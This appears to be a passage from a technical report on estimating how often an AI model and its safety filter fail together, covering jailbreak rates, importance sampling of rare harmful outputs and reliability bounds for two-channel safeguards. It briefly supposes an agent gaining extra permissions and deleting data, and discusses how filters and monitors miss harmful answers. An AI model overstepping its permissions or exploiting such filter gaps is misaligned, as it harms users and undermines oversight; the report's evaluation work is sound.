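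Jailbreaks were rare in this experiment mostly because the researchers assumed that attackers were rare. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied that rate by the assumed share of attackers. If the real share were ten times higher, the jailbreak rate would be ten times higher too.

SCARCE also needs labelled examples from the population in question to correct for the difference between a high score and an actual jailbreak. Reusing the correction from one style of attack on another raised the error to about 42%, compared with 2.9% with a new correction. The need for labelled jailbreaks limits the method because an evaluator of a strong stack has few joint failures to label.

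The estimate also has a proven guarantee, but only against being far too high. Under the proof's assumptions, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value with 95% probability. A developer who wants to show that a product is safe needs a limit on how far the estimate could be too low.

Finally, the experiment did not measure joint failures. It used a version of Llama Guard to classify answers as jailbreaks, so it did not count harmful answers that Llama Guard labeled safe. If Llama Guard were also the product's filter, those answers would be the joint failures.

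### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may give a harmful answer to the same prompt once in a million attempts. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities by importance sampling, drawing answers from a slightly altered copy of the model. They train the copy to produce the rare event more often while penalising it for departing from the original. They weight each answer by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy, which they can calculate exactly because both models assign a probability to each word in an answer.

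The researchers tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were harmless, such as the appearance of a particular word, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated separately. The table shows how many answers from GPT-2 Small were needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column also accounts for training the copy.

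| Event | Probability | Random answers | Weighted answers | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given word | 10 to 100 in a billion | 92 million | about 1,100 | about 950 times |
| Three words in order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three words in any order | 81 in a million | 37,000 | 640 | none; it cost almost twice as much |

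Of these events, those that need several words in any order are the closest to a joint failure, because several conditions must hold and they can do so in many ways. The method reduced the number of answers needed by much less for these events, partly because they were less rare and the method helps more with rarer events. But they were also harder than ordered events of similar rarity. An ordered event with a probability of 5.8 in a million needed 1,020 times fewer answers than random sampling, compared with 196 times fewer for the slightly rarer unordered event in the third row.

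An evaluator could define the event as "the answer is harmful and the filter passes it" and run the filter on every sampled answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues did not test this, but their method applies to any yes-or-no event, as long as there is a signal to train the copy on. The signal can be broader than the event. For example, to find cases where an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest training the copy to issue the delete command, which is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, but one that is too narrow is worse, because the copy may then rarely produce some of the failures that the original model is most likely to make.

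The usual warning sign, uneven weights, doesn't reveal such an omission because researchers can calculate it only from answers that the copy has produced. If the copy never produces some kind of failure, the weights can look even while the estimate is far too low. The result also applies to only one prompt, whereas a product's failure rate is an average over all the prompts it receives.

### When the mix of inputs is unknown

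Averaging over prompts depends on the operating distribution, which evaluators seldom know well. In the two-class example, the estimate is proportional to the assumed share of unusual inputs. If evaluators assume that share is 0.1% when it is really 1%, they will estimate a joint failure rate of 0.00025 instead of 0.0025, and running more tests won't correct the error.

After release, a developer can estimate the share of unusual inputs from records of use. If 10 of 10,000 recorded inputs are unusual, the share is about 0.1%, with a relative standard error of about 32%, which carries over to the estimate of the joint failure rate. Reducing this error to 5% would take about 400,000 records. That may be practical, because the developer only has to sort the records into kinds, not decide whether each input caused a failure.

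Before release, it is better to report the joint failure rate on unusual inputs separately from the share of use those inputs make up. Both parts fail together on 25% of unusual inputs, which might make up, say, 0.05% to 0.5% of use, so the overall joint failure rate is between about 0.013% and 0.13%. Readers who disagree about the share can substitute their own figure. An attacker who knows about the weakness can send only unusual inputs, and the joint failure rate on those is 25%.

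### Limits from the separate failure rates

Every joint failure is a failure of both parts, so joint failures can't be more common than the failures of either part:

P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of pA and pB

If an assistant fails on 1% of inputs and a filter misses 5% of bad answers, the upper bound on their joint failure rate is 1%, the same as with no filter.

The limit becomes more useful when an evaluator applies it to each kind of input separately. In the earlier example with short and long conversations in English and Swahili, the assistant fails on 0.40% of all inputs, so the overall limit is 0.40%. Taking the smaller of the assistant's and the filter's failure rates for each of the four kinds of conversation, and weighting by their shares of use, lowers the limit to 0.17%. The limit falls because the assistant is weak mainly in Swahili and the filter mainly in long conversations. This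 calculation requires no assumption about correlation, but it requires accurate failure rates and shares. Assuming independence within each kind would give an estimate of about 0.02%.

Engineers sometimes make a cautious estimate of each failure rate, multiply the two, and hope that the caution makes up for any dependence. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* formalises this habit by having assessors state how strongly they believe that the failures are "not worse than independence". In a simple version, an assessor is 90% sure that the assistant and filter fail together no more often than the product of their failure rates, 0.0005, and otherwise assumes the worst case, a joint failure rate of 0.01. The upper bound on the expected joint failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00145, or about 15 leaks per 10,000 inputs, nearly triple the five expected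 under independence.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

A much lower limit is possible if the safeguard may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby developed this argument in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2011), after one of them had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might plausibly argue that its design is perfect, meaning it will never fail in the relevant way however long it runs.

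Let A be the complex system and B the simple safeguard. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, there are no joint failures. A joint failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst: it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, and is the same for every input. Learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular input, so the two probabilities multiply.

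P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 inputs and there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, the joint failure rate is at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Multiplying is valid here because the 5% is the probability that B has any flaw at all, not the rate at which B fails. Multiplying two failure rates would be wrong because some inputs are harder than others for both parts.

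The 5% expresses an assessor's uncertainty, so the result is an average over two possibilities. Over a million inputs, the average is at most 50 joint failures, which combines a 95% chance of none with a 5% chance of up to 1,000.

An assessor's doubts about A and B may also be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor has reason to worry that B's developers did too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a fault common to both:

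P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, following a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for such claims. With a failure rate of 0.001 for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the total is 0.00002. Improving A and B soon stops helping because C remains. If both probabilities were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. A false assumption shared by both parts, like the one that destroyed the first Ariane 5, belongs in C.

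Littlewood and Rushby think that assessors could credibly put the chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for a very simple safeguard with a formal proof that it meets its specification. One observed failure of the safeguard raises that chance to 100%, and the limit on the joint failure rate is then just the failure rate of A. Learned filters are in this position from the start, because testers can always find some bad answers that they miss. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) studies safeguards that are "quasi-perfect", but a filter that misses several per cent of bad answers doesn't come close to that either.

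For an AI agent, a safeguard might be a short program, outside the model's control, that blocks every payment above a fixed sum or every connection to an address that isn't on a list. Developers could test and verify such a program thoroughly, but the verification would cover only the stated rule. A harmful payment below the limit would still go through. The rule engine in Yang's study may have missed dangerous actions in this way while applying every rule correctly.

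Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the problem with an American Airlines flight in 1997. A monitor treated any reading of more than 40 degrees of roll per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. How well a rule matches the real danger can vary by situation, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a matter of reliability, not perfection. The mismatches can then coincide with the system's own failures, so multiplying the two failure rates is no longer a safe way to estimate the joint rate.

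### Limits from the hardest inputs

If neither part could be perfect, knowing how much difficulty varies can still give a limit. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, consider two programs with the same difficulty function θ and the same average failure rate p. If no input has a difficulty above θmax, then θ² is never more than θmax × θ, and averaging over inputs gives

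P(both fail) ≤ θmax × p

Another version needs only the ratio k between the difficulty of the hardest input and that of the easiest. The worst possible mix contains only those two kinds of input, and Bishop and Strigini show that it gives

P(both fail) ≤ p² × (k + 1)² / 4k

This version holds when p is at most 2/(k + 1). In the two-class example, k is 500 and p is 0.15%. The table compares the limits with the true rate:

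| What the evaluator knows | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Only p | at most 1,499 |
| p, and that no input has a difficulty above 50% | at most 750 |
| p, and that the hardest inputs are 500 times as difficult as the easiest | at most 282 |
| Everything (the true rate) | 251 |
| Only p, wrongly assuming independence | 2 |

The ratio gives a limit close to the true joint failure rate in the example because the mix of inputs is nearly the worst possible. When difficulty hardly varies, the limit is close to the independence prediction. Bishop and Strigini report that among about 3,000 programs written for one simple problem, 23% failed on the hardest input and 10% on the easiest. Two such programs would on average fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts. But if the programs never fail on the easiest inputs, k is infinite and the ratio gives no useful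 limit. Making a component more reliable only on routine inputs therefore raises this limit relative to the independence prediction.

The limits depend on demanding assumptions: the two programs must have the same difficulty function, fail independently on any given input, and share no flaw in their specification. The limits also apply to the average over many possible pairs, so a particular pair could do worse. Bishop and Strigini say that nobody yet has a credible way to estimate the difficulty values for a specific safety system. They tried to derive these values from the number of faults found in 96 industrial control programs, assuming that difficulty grows with the amount of logic an input exercises, but call this work in progress. For a real shutdown system, with each half assumed to fail on 1% of demands, the limits were between 2.5 and 3.8 joint failures per 10,000 demands, compared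 with one if the failures were independent overall.

A similar argument works for a model and its filter, although they have different difficulty functions. If the filter misses at most 30% of the model's bad answers of each kind, its coverage is at least 70%, however often each kind occurs. This bound doesn't assume that the model and filter fail independently, and it remains true when the mix of inputs changes. But the filter might miss every bad answer of a kind nobody has thought of, and then the bound would no longer hold.
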